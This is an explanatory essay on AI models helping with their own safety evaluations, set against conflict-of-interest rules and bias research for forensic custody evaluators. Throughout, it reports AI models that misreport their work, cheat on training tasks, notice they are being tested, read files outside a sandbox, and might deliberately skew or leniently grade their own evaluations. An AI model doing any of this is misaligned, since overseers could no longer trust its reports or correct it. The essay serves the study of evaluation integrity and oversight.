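# Keeping AI models out of their own safety evaluations, with lessons from forensic independence rules

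## How AI safety tests are run and where the tested model takes part

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does, or could do, something harmful, such as helping a user build a weapon or deceiving the people it works for. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT, run these evaluations before releasing a new model. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests that can run to 200 pages.

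Language models, often the developer's own, now do much of the work in AI safety tests. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software that was testing it. A model takes part in its own evaluation whether it corrects a typing error in a test script or decides if its own behaviour was acceptable, but the second is plainly more worrying. Below, the target model is the model whose safety is under test, and the evaluation pipeline is the series of steps from the first test scenario to the published report.

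### One test, from scenario to release

A developer might test whether its new model will get round a rule requiring human approval for certain actions. In one hypothetical test, the target model pays bills for a small furniture maker. It may pay up to £5,000 on its own, but needs the manager's approval for anything larger. A timber merchant's bill for £8,200 is overdue, the merchant is threatening to stop deliveries, and the manager is not answering messages.

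Someone has to write the test situation. Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, takes it as a "seed instruction", a description in ordinary language of what the researcher wants to investigate. One seed provides little evidence, since a model that resists a threatening merchant may give in to a friendly one. The developer therefore wants many variants, and a model can write hundreds in the time a person takes to write a few. A model can also choose what to try next. In open-ended audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched twenty investigations in parallel, had a model read the pooled findings and propose twenty new directions, and repeated this process about fifty times.

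People still do much of the writing for the fixed test sets. Petri's first release had 111 seeds, or scenario descriptions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 and is made by Meridian Labs in collaboration with a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic tests its own models with a much longer list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, largely handwritten, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Whoever writes the scenarios determines what the test can find. For example, a set in which every merchant makes threats will produce no evidence about merchants who flatter.

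Next, the target model needs a simulated furniture maker to work for. Building one by hand means writing the invoices and emails, setting up a mock payment system, and responding to whatever the target does. An investigator model can do all of this, writing the merchant's emails and making up the payment system's replies as the session goes along. In Petri, whose documentation calls this model the "auditor", it can also set the target's standing instructions, roll the conversation back to try a different approach, or "prefill", which means writing part of the target's side of the conversation. Anthropic says this lets a researcher test a hypothesis about a model with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Researchers can therefore run more sessions. There were about 4,100 for each model in the September 2026 card, some containing dozens of separate conversations.

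The developer gives up some realism. If the made-up payment system returns something no real one would, the target may recognize that it is in a test and act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's card showing that readings of the model's internals linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures also came from a judge model.

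A judge model scores another model's output or behaviour. It reads the transcript, which is the full record of a session, and marks it against written criteria. In the furniture test, it might give one mark for bypassing the approval and another for misleading the manager afterwards. Anthropic has its judge score nearly every transcript on several dozen criteria, whatever the topic, which comes to well over a hundred thousand marks per target model. A person who spent half an hour on each of the 4,100 sessions would need a working year to read them all once. Some grading doesn't need a model. A few lines of code can check whether money left the account without a recorded approval, and Anthropic uses this type of check in its tests of browser agents. Code is much less useful for deciding whether the target's later email to the manager was honest.

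The software that connects these steps starts the sandbox (an isolated computer where the target should be unable to do damage), passes messages back and forth, stores the transcripts and adds up the marks. Faults in this software can be mistaken for findings about the target. Gray Swan, a security firm that attacks models to test them, discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier Anthropic system cards had let the models reason first, because a default setting had changed. In the furniture test, a session that crashes before the payment step might count as one in which the target behaved well. A coding model can read the error logs and repair the fault far faster than an engineer can, so it is tempting to give it the job near a deadline. This work may also get the least scrutiny, because reviewers who would argue over a mark can easily approve a bug fix without checking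 it closely.

The next step is to turn the marks into findings. Suppose the judge model flags 36 of 400 furniture sessions, or 9%. If whoever analyses the results rereads the flagged sessions and decides that in 12 the manager's last message could pass for approval, the rate falls to 6%. Both figures are defensible. A model can sort and summarise thousands of transcripts, more than any team would read, and Petri's judge ranks the most concerning ones first for human readers. Averages alone would mislead those readers. Anthropic pointed out that a model that gives detailed chemical-weapons guidance a quarter of the time can get a similar middling score for cooperating with misuse to one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

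The developer writes the system card from the analysis. A model can draft passages, check figures against the data, or compare the draft with staff discussions during the work. Anthropic gave an earlier model this last task for the September 2026 card, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. The appeal is again that a model can handle the volume, since no single employee has read every internal discussion.

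People decide whether to release a model. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic reported on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, then decided which safeguards the model needed. However, a model may have shaped most of what the decision-makers read.

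### How close the evaluator is to the target

When a developer has a model grade the furniture session, the choice of model matters. The grader closest to the tested model is the target model itself, in the same session. Just after it pays the merchant, the developer asks it whether it kept to the rule. Everything it wrote is still in its context, including the reasoning that led to the payment. Such self-reports are sometimes false. Anthropic used a classifier to screen training sessions for final reports that contradicted what the model had done, and flagged 0.18% of them for Mythos 5.1 on the set of tasks it used to compare models. The classifier picks out only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher.

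A developer can instead paste the transcript into a fresh context, a new session in which the model has no record of its earlier work. The model still has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. If those weights make it likely to read silence as consent, it is likely to do so in the new session too. Products with different names can also share the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so if one graded the other, the same model would be grading itself in a fresh context.

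An earlier model of the same family is one step further from the tested model. A family here means models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. Anthropic's judge for Mythos 5.1 was its predecessor, Mythos 5. The two models have different weights, but how much their judgements differ has to be measured. Earlier models also tend to be weaker, which can make them worse checkers. Anthropic had used older models to check the computer-use tasks on which it trained Mythos 5.1, and they missed some of the ways to cheat that Mythos 5.1 then found. A later audit concluded that around half of those tasks either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic also blamed its failure to recheck old tasks after improving its methods, so weak checkers were only part of the cause.

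Another developer's model has the least in common with the target, though both will have learned from much of the same public internet. The obstacle to using one is mostly practical, because Anthropic's test sessions can include copies of its internal code, which few companies would want to send to a competitor's servers. The target's developer can avoid that problem by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but such a model is usually less capable.

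### Favouritism, shared blind spots and deliberate distortion

A judge model shows favouritism if it passes a session that it would have failed had another company's model produced it. This can happen without intent, through a habit picked up in training. Anthropic tests for it by having a model grade the same transcript of unacceptable behaviour twice, described once as Claude's work and once as that of another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of ten more lenient when the transcript was described as Claude's. The difference is small, but the test measures only the effect of the label. It would not detect leniency toward a familiar writing style, which would raise both scores equally.

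Developers can counter a judge's favouritism by removing the author's name from the transcript. If the style still reveals the author, they can use a judge that doesn't favour that author. If the bias is consistently in one direction, they can also detect it by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts, and then correct for it.

Hiding the author from the judge does not correct a mistake that the judge and target share. Suppose the merchant writes "your manager told me it was fine" and the target model takes this for approval. A judge model that reads such claims the same way would pass the session whoever the author was. Mythos 5.1 shows this weakness. It accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify more readily than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, and about as readily as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also the judge in this comparison, so a model with this weakness can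 evidently recognise at least some cases of it in a transcript, but its marks cannot show how many it missed.

To catch a blind spot that models share, a developer needs an evaluator that makes different errors, such as a human grader, a check in code, another developer's model or an outside tester. Ten more copies of the same judge would add almost nothing because they would agree with one another. In one of thousands of trials at a partner organisation, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught this and other recent incidents. These incidents don't establish that the internal evaluations fell short because models share blind spots. Anthropic lists several gaps in its audit, including very long tasks and languages other than English, and people could have left those gaps when choosing scenarios, even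 if no model was involved.

The remaining possibility is that a model deliberately skews the evaluation because it has acquired aims that its developer did not intend and the result affects those aims. Anthropic raised this risk when discussing Opus 4.6's debugging of test software. It judged the risk not significant because it considered its current training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of that kind, and because it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the tests behind that finding may have run on software that the model had helped to repair.

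Measuring a model's average bias is of limited use against deliberate distortion, because the model could grade fairly in almost every case, especially when it recognised that it was being checked. Limiting what the model can alter is more useful. The developer can deny it write access to the test code and stored results, keep logs where it can't access them, and have each change approved by someone who understands it. Someone else can also rerun the test from an untouched copy. None of these measures would correct a model that grades too leniently or doesn't fully understand what it is grading.

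### The model's conflict of interest and the developer's

A psychologist who assesses a parent for a custody court may be compromised by having once treated that parent or by depending on one side for the fee. AI evaluations have rough counterparts to both conflicts of interest. The model's conflict arises when the tested model or a close relative helps produce the verdict. "Interest" is shorthand here, since a model's grading can be biased even if the model doesn't want anything. The developer's conflict is an ordinary commercial one. The company that tests the model also sells it and has usually set the thresholds for judging it safe enough. This conflict would remain even if human employees did all the evaluation work.

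Complaints about system cards often concern the developer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that Anthropic had reported safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One was the British institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's decision that its newest model did not trigger one of the company's own risk thresholds. Having a competitor's model do the grading would answer neither complaint. Conversely, an independent laboratory that used the tested model as its judge would remove the developer's conflict of interest but not the one created by the model judging itself.

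The conflict of interest in a developer testing its own model can worsen the conflict in a model helping to test itself. Most of the evaluations in the September 2026 card took place inside Anthropic, on a commercial developer's schedule, and schedule pressure leads staff to delegate work to the model. When Anthropic described the debugging of Opus 4.6, it warned that as timelines stay compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

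## Independence rules for custody and other forensic evaluators

When separating parents cannot agree on where their child should live, a judge decides, and may first ask a psychologist to investigate the family in a custody evaluation. The psychologist usually interviews the parents and children, watches them together, gives psychological tests, reads school and medical records, and speaks to outsiders such as teachers and doctors. The report helps the judge apply the legal standard for these decisions, the "best interests of the child". Few families reach this stage. *Child Custody Evaluations* (Babb, Danziger and colleagues, 2009), a literature review for Maryland's courts, reports that parents settle 90% of disputes themselves.

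A judge who orders a custody evaluation relies on the evaluator's account of the family. Both parents have a lot to lose, and the one who comes off worse in the report has a strong reason to attack the evaluator. Managers who decide whether to release an AI model also rely on other people's evaluations, but they rarely face an opponent who wants to discredit those evaluations.

Most of the rules for custody evaluators come from the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. Its ethics code binds its members, but its *Guidelines for Child Custody Evaluations in Family Law Proceedings* (2022) are advisory. Its *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology*, adopted in 2011, are also advisory and cover psychological work for courts of every kind, including opinions on whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. The American Psychology-Law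 Society, which helped write the specialty guidelines, lists them as extended through 31 December 2026. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts, whose members include judges and lawyers as well as psychologists, published its own custody guidelines in 2022.

Advisory rules can gain legal force. According to Babb and colleagues, Florida, Pennsylvania and South Carolina had made the psychologists' custody guidelines enforceable by statute.

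### Treating the parents and the evidence fairly

Under the Specialty Guidelines, a psychologist who examines someone for a court should weigh all the data and rival explanations impartially. The psychologist may still argue forcefully for a conclusion if the evidence presented is representative and complete. An evaluator with no ties to either parent can still be biased. The American Psychological Association gives the example of an evaluator who assumes that joint custody is always better for children than sole custody. Such an evaluator would start out against any parent who asks for sole custody. The association encourages evaluators to be sceptical of their own objectivity and to consult colleagues when something threatens it.

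Evaluators should also use the same methods for both parents where they reasonably can, including the choice of tests, the length of interviews and the effort put into finding outside sources. If an evaluator interviews the mother for six hours and the father for one, the extra five hours may explain why the evaluator recorded more worrying remarks from her. A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor faces the same problem if the investigator model pressed one of them for longer. When a difference is unavoidable, for example because one parent needs an interpreter or a translated test, the evaluator should consider how it might have affected the results.

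No single source of data is enough for a custody evaluation. Parents try to make a good impression in interviews, grandparents take sides, and a personality test may reveal little about how someone looks after a child. The American Psychological Association therefore advises evaluators to combine sources with different strengths and weaknesses. A second interview with the same parent adds less than a school attendance record, because the parent can't influence the record. If an evaluator relies on a claim that nobody else has confirmed, the Specialty Guidelines call for the evaluator to disclose that and explain why they relied on it.

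The custody guidelines also cover software. Computerised scoring can reduce arithmetic mistakes, and a computer-generated interpretation may suggest ideas worth checking, but the psychologist should understand the basis for the interpretation and must not let it replace professional judgement. This is the closest the guidelines come to a rule on judge models. The December 2024 draft of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) goes further on disclosure and would require psychologists to reveal their use of generative AI if it contributed substantively to their work or affected their judgement.

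Private contact with one side creates a different problem. If the father's lawyer calls the evaluator with a damaging story about the mother, her lawyer can't respond to it unless someone passes it on. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts discourages evaluators from discussing the substance of a case with one side alone. The American Psychological Association advises them to tell the parents at the start that any communication relevant to the evaluation will go to the court and to both lawyers. It makes some allowance for practical matters, so a court-appointed evaluator might raise a payment problem or a possible withdrawal directly with the judge. A judge model that reads the target's explanation for breaking a rule also gets only one side, because nobody in the transcript argues the other.

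Good records let other people check what the evaluator did. Forensic psychologists should document everything they consider, including notes, recordings, test scores and correspondence, in enough detail for a court to examine it. When a court properly demands the file, the file should include any draft report that the psychologist gave to a party or lawyer, so the other side can see whether a criticism in the draft is missing from the final version. Under the custody guidelines, evaluators should also report evidence that seems to contradict their opinion and explain how they weighed it.

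These records are useful partly because a hostile lawyer will read them. An AI developer can keep a more complete file than any psychologist, including every word a judge model wrote, but outsiders gain little from it if only the developer's staff can open it.

Evaluators must also limit their conclusions to what they have examined. An evaluator who has examined only the mother should not compare her with the father or recommend how to divide the child's time. If someone refuses to take part, the evaluator should explain how the missing information weakens the conclusions. Under the Specialty Guidelines, a report should separate the psychologist's observations from their inferences. "The child cried when her father arrived" is an observation, while "she is afraid of him" is an inference that a judge might reject.

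The American Psychological Association acknowledges that psychologists disagree about whether an evaluator should recommend who gets custody, and it asks evaluators to know the arguments on both sides. Some believe the recommendation is the most useful part of the report. Others object that it rests on values and law, which are for the judge to decide. AI developers have a similar choice. An evaluator can report that a model bypassed an approval rule in 6% of sessions without saying whether 6% is low enough for release.

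### The test for a multiple relationship

Psychologists have a multiple relationship when they hold a professional role with someone and also have another role with that person or a relationship with someone close to them. Promising such a relationship in the future also counts. Under Standard 3.05 of the association's ethics code, a psychologist must refrain from a multiple relationship if it could reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or otherwise risks exploiting or harming the other person. A multiple relationship that would not reasonably be expected to have these effects is not unethical under the code. The 2024 draft keeps both the test and this qualification, under a new number.

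An evaluator who once sat on a large charity committee with the father's cousin could probably take the case, but one who had treated the father for depression could not. The custody guidelines list evaluating a current or former therapy patient as an example of a multiple relationship. They also list the reverse, in which a psychologist evaluates a parent and later becomes that parent's therapist. Moving from evaluator to parenting coordinator, a professional who helps separated parents carry out their arrangements, may also create a conflict.

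The words "reasonably be expected" mean that the mother does not have to prove that her husband's former therapist wrote a biased report. That would be hard to prove, because the therapist may sincerely believe the report is fair and nobody knows what another psychologist would have written. The Specialty Guidelines instead suggest that psychologists consider whether a prudent and competent colleague in the same position would expect their decision-making to suffer.

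The ethics code also allows for circumstances that a psychologist can't control. If a harmful relationship arises unexpectedly, such as when a parent starts dating the psychologist's brother, the psychologist must take reasonable steps to resolve it in the interests of the people affected. If the law, an institution's policy or extraordinary circumstances require a psychologist to serve in two roles in a court case, the psychologist must explain both roles and the limits of confidentiality at the outset. In a remote area with only one qualified psychologist, these provisions may allow a compromised evaluation where there would otherwise be none.

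In an emergency, such as a parent becoming suicidal during an evaluation, the Specialty Guidelines permit the evaluator to provide short-term care to prevent imminent harm. The evaluator should then inform the court or the lawyer who arranged the evaluation, and consider whether it is still possible to continue as evaluator. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it is somewhat similar, since staff under time pressure gave the model a second role. A release deadline is a much weaker justification than a risk of suicide, but in both cases someone should disclose the extra role and then reconsider whether the evaluation can stand.

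An assistant can also have a conflict of interest. Under both the 2024 draft and the current code, psychologists should avoid delegating work to someone whose multiple relationship may impair that person's objectivity. They must also choose people who can do the work competently, and supervise them. A custody evaluator could not get around the rule by having the father's sister score his personality test, even if the evaluator wrote the whole report. By the same reasoning, a developer should care about a model's ties to the target both when the model repairs the scoring software and when it acts as the judge.

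This test would let the target model do some jobs in its own safety evaluation, such as correcting the spelling in a list of scenarios, which is unlikely to change the result. The test would bar it from judging whether its own payment to the timber merchant broke the approval rule, because that judgment plainly could change the result. For jobs between these two, applying the phrase "reasonably be expected" requires some evidence about how models behave when they do them.

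### Why a therapist makes a poor court expert

In 1997, psychologist Stuart Greenberg and law professor Daniel Shuman made the best-known argument for separating roles. They maintained that treating a patient and giving expert opinions about the same patient in court are irreconcilable roles, and listed ten differences between the two relationships.

Suppose a psychologist has treated a mother for two years, and the mother's lawyer asks for an opinion on whether she should have custody. The psychologist knows the father almost entirely through the mother's complaints. This is usually acceptable in therapy, because the aim is to help the patient and the therapist has little need to check whether the complaints are accurate. An expert for the court would have to check. The therapist has also spent two years being supportive, while an evaluator needs enough distance to conclude that the patient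 is the worse parent. If the therapist reaches that conclusion and says so in court, the therapy will probably end.

The argument applies even to honest, competent therapists, because treating a patient well gives them sympathy and one-sided information that make a forensic evaluation difficult. Training may not help much, since expertise in treating depression differs from expertise in the legal questions a custody judge has to answer. Greenberg and Shuman reasoned from the nature of the two roles, so they explain why bias is likely but don't measure how large it is.

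In 2007, however, the psychologist Tom Heltzel argued in the same journal that the roles are compatible. The most obvious argument for using the therapist is that they know the parent better. An evaluator may spend a few hours with a parent who knows that custody depends on the impression they make, whereas the therapist has seen the same person on good and bad days over two years. Excluding the therapist could deprive the judge of the best evidence available, and it also means finding and paying a second psychologist.

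The rules partly address the point about knowledge by letting the therapist give the court information without recommending an outcome. Under the Specialty Guidelines, a therapist can ordinarily testify about a patient's history, diagnosis, progress and likely future course without taking on a forensic role. Comparing the merits of two parenting arrangements is part of that role, so the custody guidelines ask treating psychologists not to make recommendations on custody or parenting time. In practice, the line can be thin. Testimony that a mother's depression is under control supports her case for custody even if the therapist never mentions custody.

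The guidelines also don't rule out combining the two roles. A psychologist asked to provide both services should disclose the risk and try to refer one of the services to another psychologist. If that fails, the American Psychological Association suggests weighing the risks and benefits, separating the services widely in time, asking the court for directions and consulting colleagues. This is noticeably less strict than Greenberg and Shuman's position, and it leaves much to the judgement of the person with the conflict.

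The distinction between supplying evidence and giving the verdict carries over well to AI. A target model may be the only source for some information, such as how it interpreted an ambiguous instruction. A developer can ask the model, record its answer, look for corroboration in the transcript, and still have someone else decide whether the model broke the rule.

### An independent evaluator can still use a bad method

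Psychologists distinguish between reliability, the consistency of a test's results, and validity, whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Independence guarantees neither. Two psychologists with no ties to a family could give both parents the same invalid questionnaire, score it identically and agree on who should have custody, and their report would be impartial but useless to the judge.

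In 2005 the psychologists Robert Emery, Randy Otto and William O'Donohue argued that this objection applied to much custody evaluation. They found little scientific support for many of the tests in use, including some designed specifically for custody cases, and thought that evaluators should offer only opinions with an adequate scientific basis. This criticism came from within forensic psychology, as Otto chaired the committee that revised the field's Specialty Guidelines.

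In a literature review four years later, Babb and colleagues reached similar conclusions. They found that practitioners broadly agreed on what an evaluation should contain but not on how to carry it out. Many writers recommended watching parents with their children, for instance, but few agreed on a procedure. Experts also disagreed sharply about common psychological tests such as the Rorschach, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. One author wanted to exclude several of these tests from custody work because psychologists had designed them for other purposes, while others thought they helped verify what parents reported. The reviewers also found no empirical research showing that any one set of professional guidelines worked better than another.

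The reviewers advised Maryland's courts to use custody evaluations less, because the methods of collecting data lacked empirical validation. They said courts unwilling to do this should at least set clear criteria for what evidence to admit and how much weight to give it. They also wanted psychological testing restricted to validated instruments designed to assess parenting or parent-child relationships.

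The most severe official verdict came from New York, where the state's commission on forensic custody evaluations reported in December 2021, with members voting 11 to 9 in favour of abolishing the evaluations. The majority considered them biased, harmful to children and without scientific or legal value. The other nine members preferred to reform the system. Without an evaluator, a judge still has to decide, and may have little to go on except what the parents and their lawyers say about each other.

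The American Psychological Association's 2022 guidelines address part of the criticism. Under them, evaluators should choose valid and reliable methods, and consider a test's known error rates and peer-review history before using it. They should not make recommendations without adequate support from the facts of the case or psychological research. An evaluator who followed this advice would drop the worst tests. But the guidelines are advisory, and good tests don't establish that the final recommendation is right. A personality test may measure a mother's anxiety accurately without showing whether a particular child would have a better life with her or with an impatient father.

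That larger question is hard to study because nobody can observe how a child would have fared under the other custody arrangement. Researchers can compare groups of families, but those who need an evaluation tend to have more serious conflicts than those who settle. Babb and colleagues urged Maryland to support research into how evaluations affect families in the short and long term. Even without convincing results of that kind, strict independence rules are worth having because they prevent one avoidable kind of error, but a judge can't determine how much to trust a report from its compliance with them.

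The same criticism applies to AI evaluations. Replacing a developer's own judge model with a competitor's removes one reason to suspect favouritism, but the new judge could still work from criteria that miss the most dangerous behaviour, or grade sessions from an unconvincing simulation. AI developers have one advantage over custody researchers in that they can write a session in which the target definitely breaks a rule and see whether the judge flags it.

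### Where the comparison with a model breaks down

The rules above were made for a person who remembers previous cases, earns a living from the work and could be punished for doing it badly, a description that fits an AI model poorly.

A psychologist who has treated a parent can't choose to forget it, but memories and attachments may fade, so the suggestion to separate treatment and evaluation widely in time makes sense for people. Starting a model in a fresh context removes its record of an earlier session immediately, and waiting longer would not reduce any leniency in its weights. A developer can also unintentionally reintroduce information from that session by giving the model saved notes or including the transcript in later training.

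Human evaluators are also separate people, so when the American Psychological Association recommends consulting a colleague, it can assume that the colleague has had a different education and worked on different cases. A second session of the same model has the same training as the first and no separate case experience.

The Specialty Guidelines tell psychologists to avoid contingent fees, which depend on how the case turns out, because a psychologist who gets paid only if the father wins has an obvious reason to favour him. A model receives no fee, and the money from a successful release goes to the developer, so the nearest equivalent is the model's training. If staff who were inclined to excuse the company's products rewarded a judge model whenever they agreed with its marks, the model could learn to be lenient before it saw the session it was asked to judge. A psychologist can disclose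 a fee arrangement, but this kind of leniency wouldn't appear in a contract, so the developer would have to test for it.

Psychologists can also lose their licences. Licensing boards that adopt the ethics code can impose their own penalties, whether or not the psychologist belongs to the association. *Best practices for structuring a family court parenting plan evaluation* (Martindale and Shear, 2023) states that a court's appointment order makes the evaluator answerable directly to the court, though some jurisdictions protect evaluators from claims for damages. These threats may be weaker in practice than the rules suggest. Babb and colleagues cited a finding that fewer than 1% of evaluators had faced disciplinary action after complaints about their evaluations, which could reflect good work, lax enforcement or both.

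No board can discipline a model. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but has no good reason to assume that the prospect of this makes the model judge more carefully. Responsibility therefore has to rest with people who can be held to account. Under the rule on delegation, psychologists who hand work to an assistant must supervise and review it. An engineer who assigns grading to a model could have the same duty and sign the result.

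The greatest difference favours the model, because its bias can be tested repeatedly. A custody evaluator can meet a family for the first time only once, and no court can rerun the evaluation with the mother's and father's names exchanged, so rules for psychologists have to rely on what people reasonably expect to cause bias. A developer can restart a judge model, show it the same transcript a thousand times and change one detail, as Anthropic did with the author's name in its test for favouritism. If repeated tests find that a particular conflict has almost no effect, the developer has better grounds for tolerating it than any custody court has for letting a former therapist serve as evaluator.

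Such tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. An error they miss also does more harm when the same judge model is copied across many sessions. A psychologist who is too trusting of charming fathers will harm the families on one caseload, and other psychologists will have different weaknesses, but a judge model with a similar flaw can apply it to every session used for a system card. Test results also go out of date quickly for models. A psychologist may practise for thirty years, while a developer can replace its judge model within months, and the old model's results won't show whether the new one is fair.

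## Studies of bias in human evaluators and of what reduces it

Many of the rules for custody evaluators are based on what a sensible psychologist would expect to cause bias. These expectations can be too strict or too lax, and researchers have tested only a few of them. The best evidence concerns experts paid for a day's work by one side in a court case, a much weaker tie than a therapist has to a patient. "Adversarial allegiance" is the usual term for an expert's drift toward the side that hired them.

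### Experts who thought they were working for one side

Prosecution and defence lawyers often hire their own psychologists, who assess the same offender and reach different conclusions. Lawyers deliberately look for experts who seem likely to support their case, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the fee changed anyone's mind. Prosecutors have a reason to choose a psychologist who has always given high risk scores, and her scores will favour them even if the fee has no effect on her.

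Psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini had already found lopsided scores in real proceedings in Texas, where opposing experts had rated the same sex offenders with the same instruments. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) gives the two possible explanations. Lawyers may select experts who already favor their side, or experts may start to favor a side once it has hired them. Court records can't separate these two effects, because nobody assigns experts to sides at random.

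Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues staged a legal case for their study *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two common risk-assessment tools. In return, the experts would later score case files for a state agency, for which they would be paid $100 a file. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states took the training and 108 returned about three weeks later to score the files.

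*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) describes an experiment in which a retired lawyer told experts that a large case was under way over whether certain sex offenders should stay confined after finishing their sentences. He told a randomly chosen half of the experts that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence, then spent about fifteen minutes presenting that side's view. All the experts scored the same files, which came from real past cases with the identifying details removed. The researchers discarded the data from four people who guessed that the case was fake.

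One of the instruments was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which an evaluator rates twenty traits for a total score out of 40. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher, on average, than those who believed they were working for the defence. This happened on all three main files. A fourth file, which only some of the experts scored, described a man with very few psychopathic traits, and the researchers found some sign that scores on it had little room to fall.

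Researchers often express a gap like this as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 4 points and the averages are 3.4 points apart, *d* is 0.85, which was the largest effect in the experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means about 80% of the defence's experts score an offender lower than the average prosecution expert does. With no effect, 50% would.

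The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert did. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter a lot because evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 as the threshold for psychopathy.

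Scores on the other instrument, the Static-99R, moved in the same direction but by less. The difference was statistically significant (too large to attribute easily to chance) in only one of the four cases. This is probably because the Static-99R consists mostly of recorded facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. With the PCL-R, evaluators must judge whether a man is "glib" or "superficially charming", which leaves more room for their own opinion. In the furniture-maker test, checking for an unapproved payment is like scoring the Static-99R, while judging the honesty of the target's email is more like scoring the PCL-R.

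Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, for *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective and that some experts in the study showed no bias. But experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not predict which experts would be biased, so a court could not have avoided the problem by hiring people with better credentials.

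The experiment shows that experts' scores can change depending on which side they believe they are working for, but it doesn't show which group was wrong. Nobody scored the files for a neutral court, so the prosecution's experts may have been too harsh, the defence's too lenient, or both. The effect could also be larger or smaller in real trials. Experts may work with the same lawyers for months and hope for more business, which could strengthen their allegiance, but they also expect a hostile cross-examination, which could restrain it.

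Randomly assigning experts to sides lets researchers test for allegiance, but in real cases the choice of expert can also skew the evidence. A lawyer who picks a reliably harsh psychologist still gives the court a skewed opinion. An AI developer could make the same mistake by trying five judge models and keeping the one whose marks it found most reasonable, even if all five graded its products exactly as they graded anyone else's.

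### Bias in the choice of evidence

Later experiments found that allegiance can affect an expert's work without changing the final rating. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter recruited 100 specialists in how easily questioning can distort a witness's memory. They told each one, at random, that either the prosecution or the defence wanted their help, then gave them a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated sexual abuse case. Some read a version full of suggestive questions, and others a sounder one.

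When the interview was badly flawed, experts on both sides planned to testify about its flaws. Favouritism towards the side that had approached them appeared only when the interview was fairly sound. In that case, experts on the two sides planned to discuss different evidence, but their ratings of the interview's quality and the child's accuracy did not differ significantly. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, has a misleading title on this point.

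Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar pattern in Germany. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case file about alleged child abuse. Each participant first received a letter and the summary of a phone call from the defence, from a lawyer for the alleged victim, or from the court. They then rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence that had influenced them most.

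The credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. Otzipka and Volbert also scored each list of evidence from −1 (everything on it helped the defence) to +1 (everything helped the alleged victim). All the groups leaned toward the defence, which is unsurprising because German evaluators must rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible. But participants working for the defence leaned an average of 0.19 further than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

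That result only just reached statistical significance, and the study had fewer participants than planned because so many volunteers failed a test of basic knowledge. It would be weak evidence alone, but together with McAuliff and Arter's result it gives a good reason to check more than the final score. A developer that only compares two judge models' scores for a session could miss that one of them ignored the most worrying message in the transcript.

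Evaluators can also differ in how they present results. Otzipka and Volbert cite research by Chevalier and colleagues in which experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hired them. A model developer makes a comparable choice when it describes a 6% failure rate as "rare" or as "about one session in seventeen".

The causes of allegiance are still uncertain. Otzipka and Volbert list a feeling of belonging to a team, a tendency to notice evidence that fits what the client has said, and financial dependence on the client. A language model doesn't depend on a client for income, but it can read a one-sided briefing before it sees the evidence.

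### Case details that change what examiners see

Irrelevant information can affect the judgement even of an evaluator who has no client, an effect psychologists call contextual bias. The best-known example comes from fingerprint examination, in which an expert compares a print from a crime scene with a suspect's. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. Several examiners checked the match and agreed.

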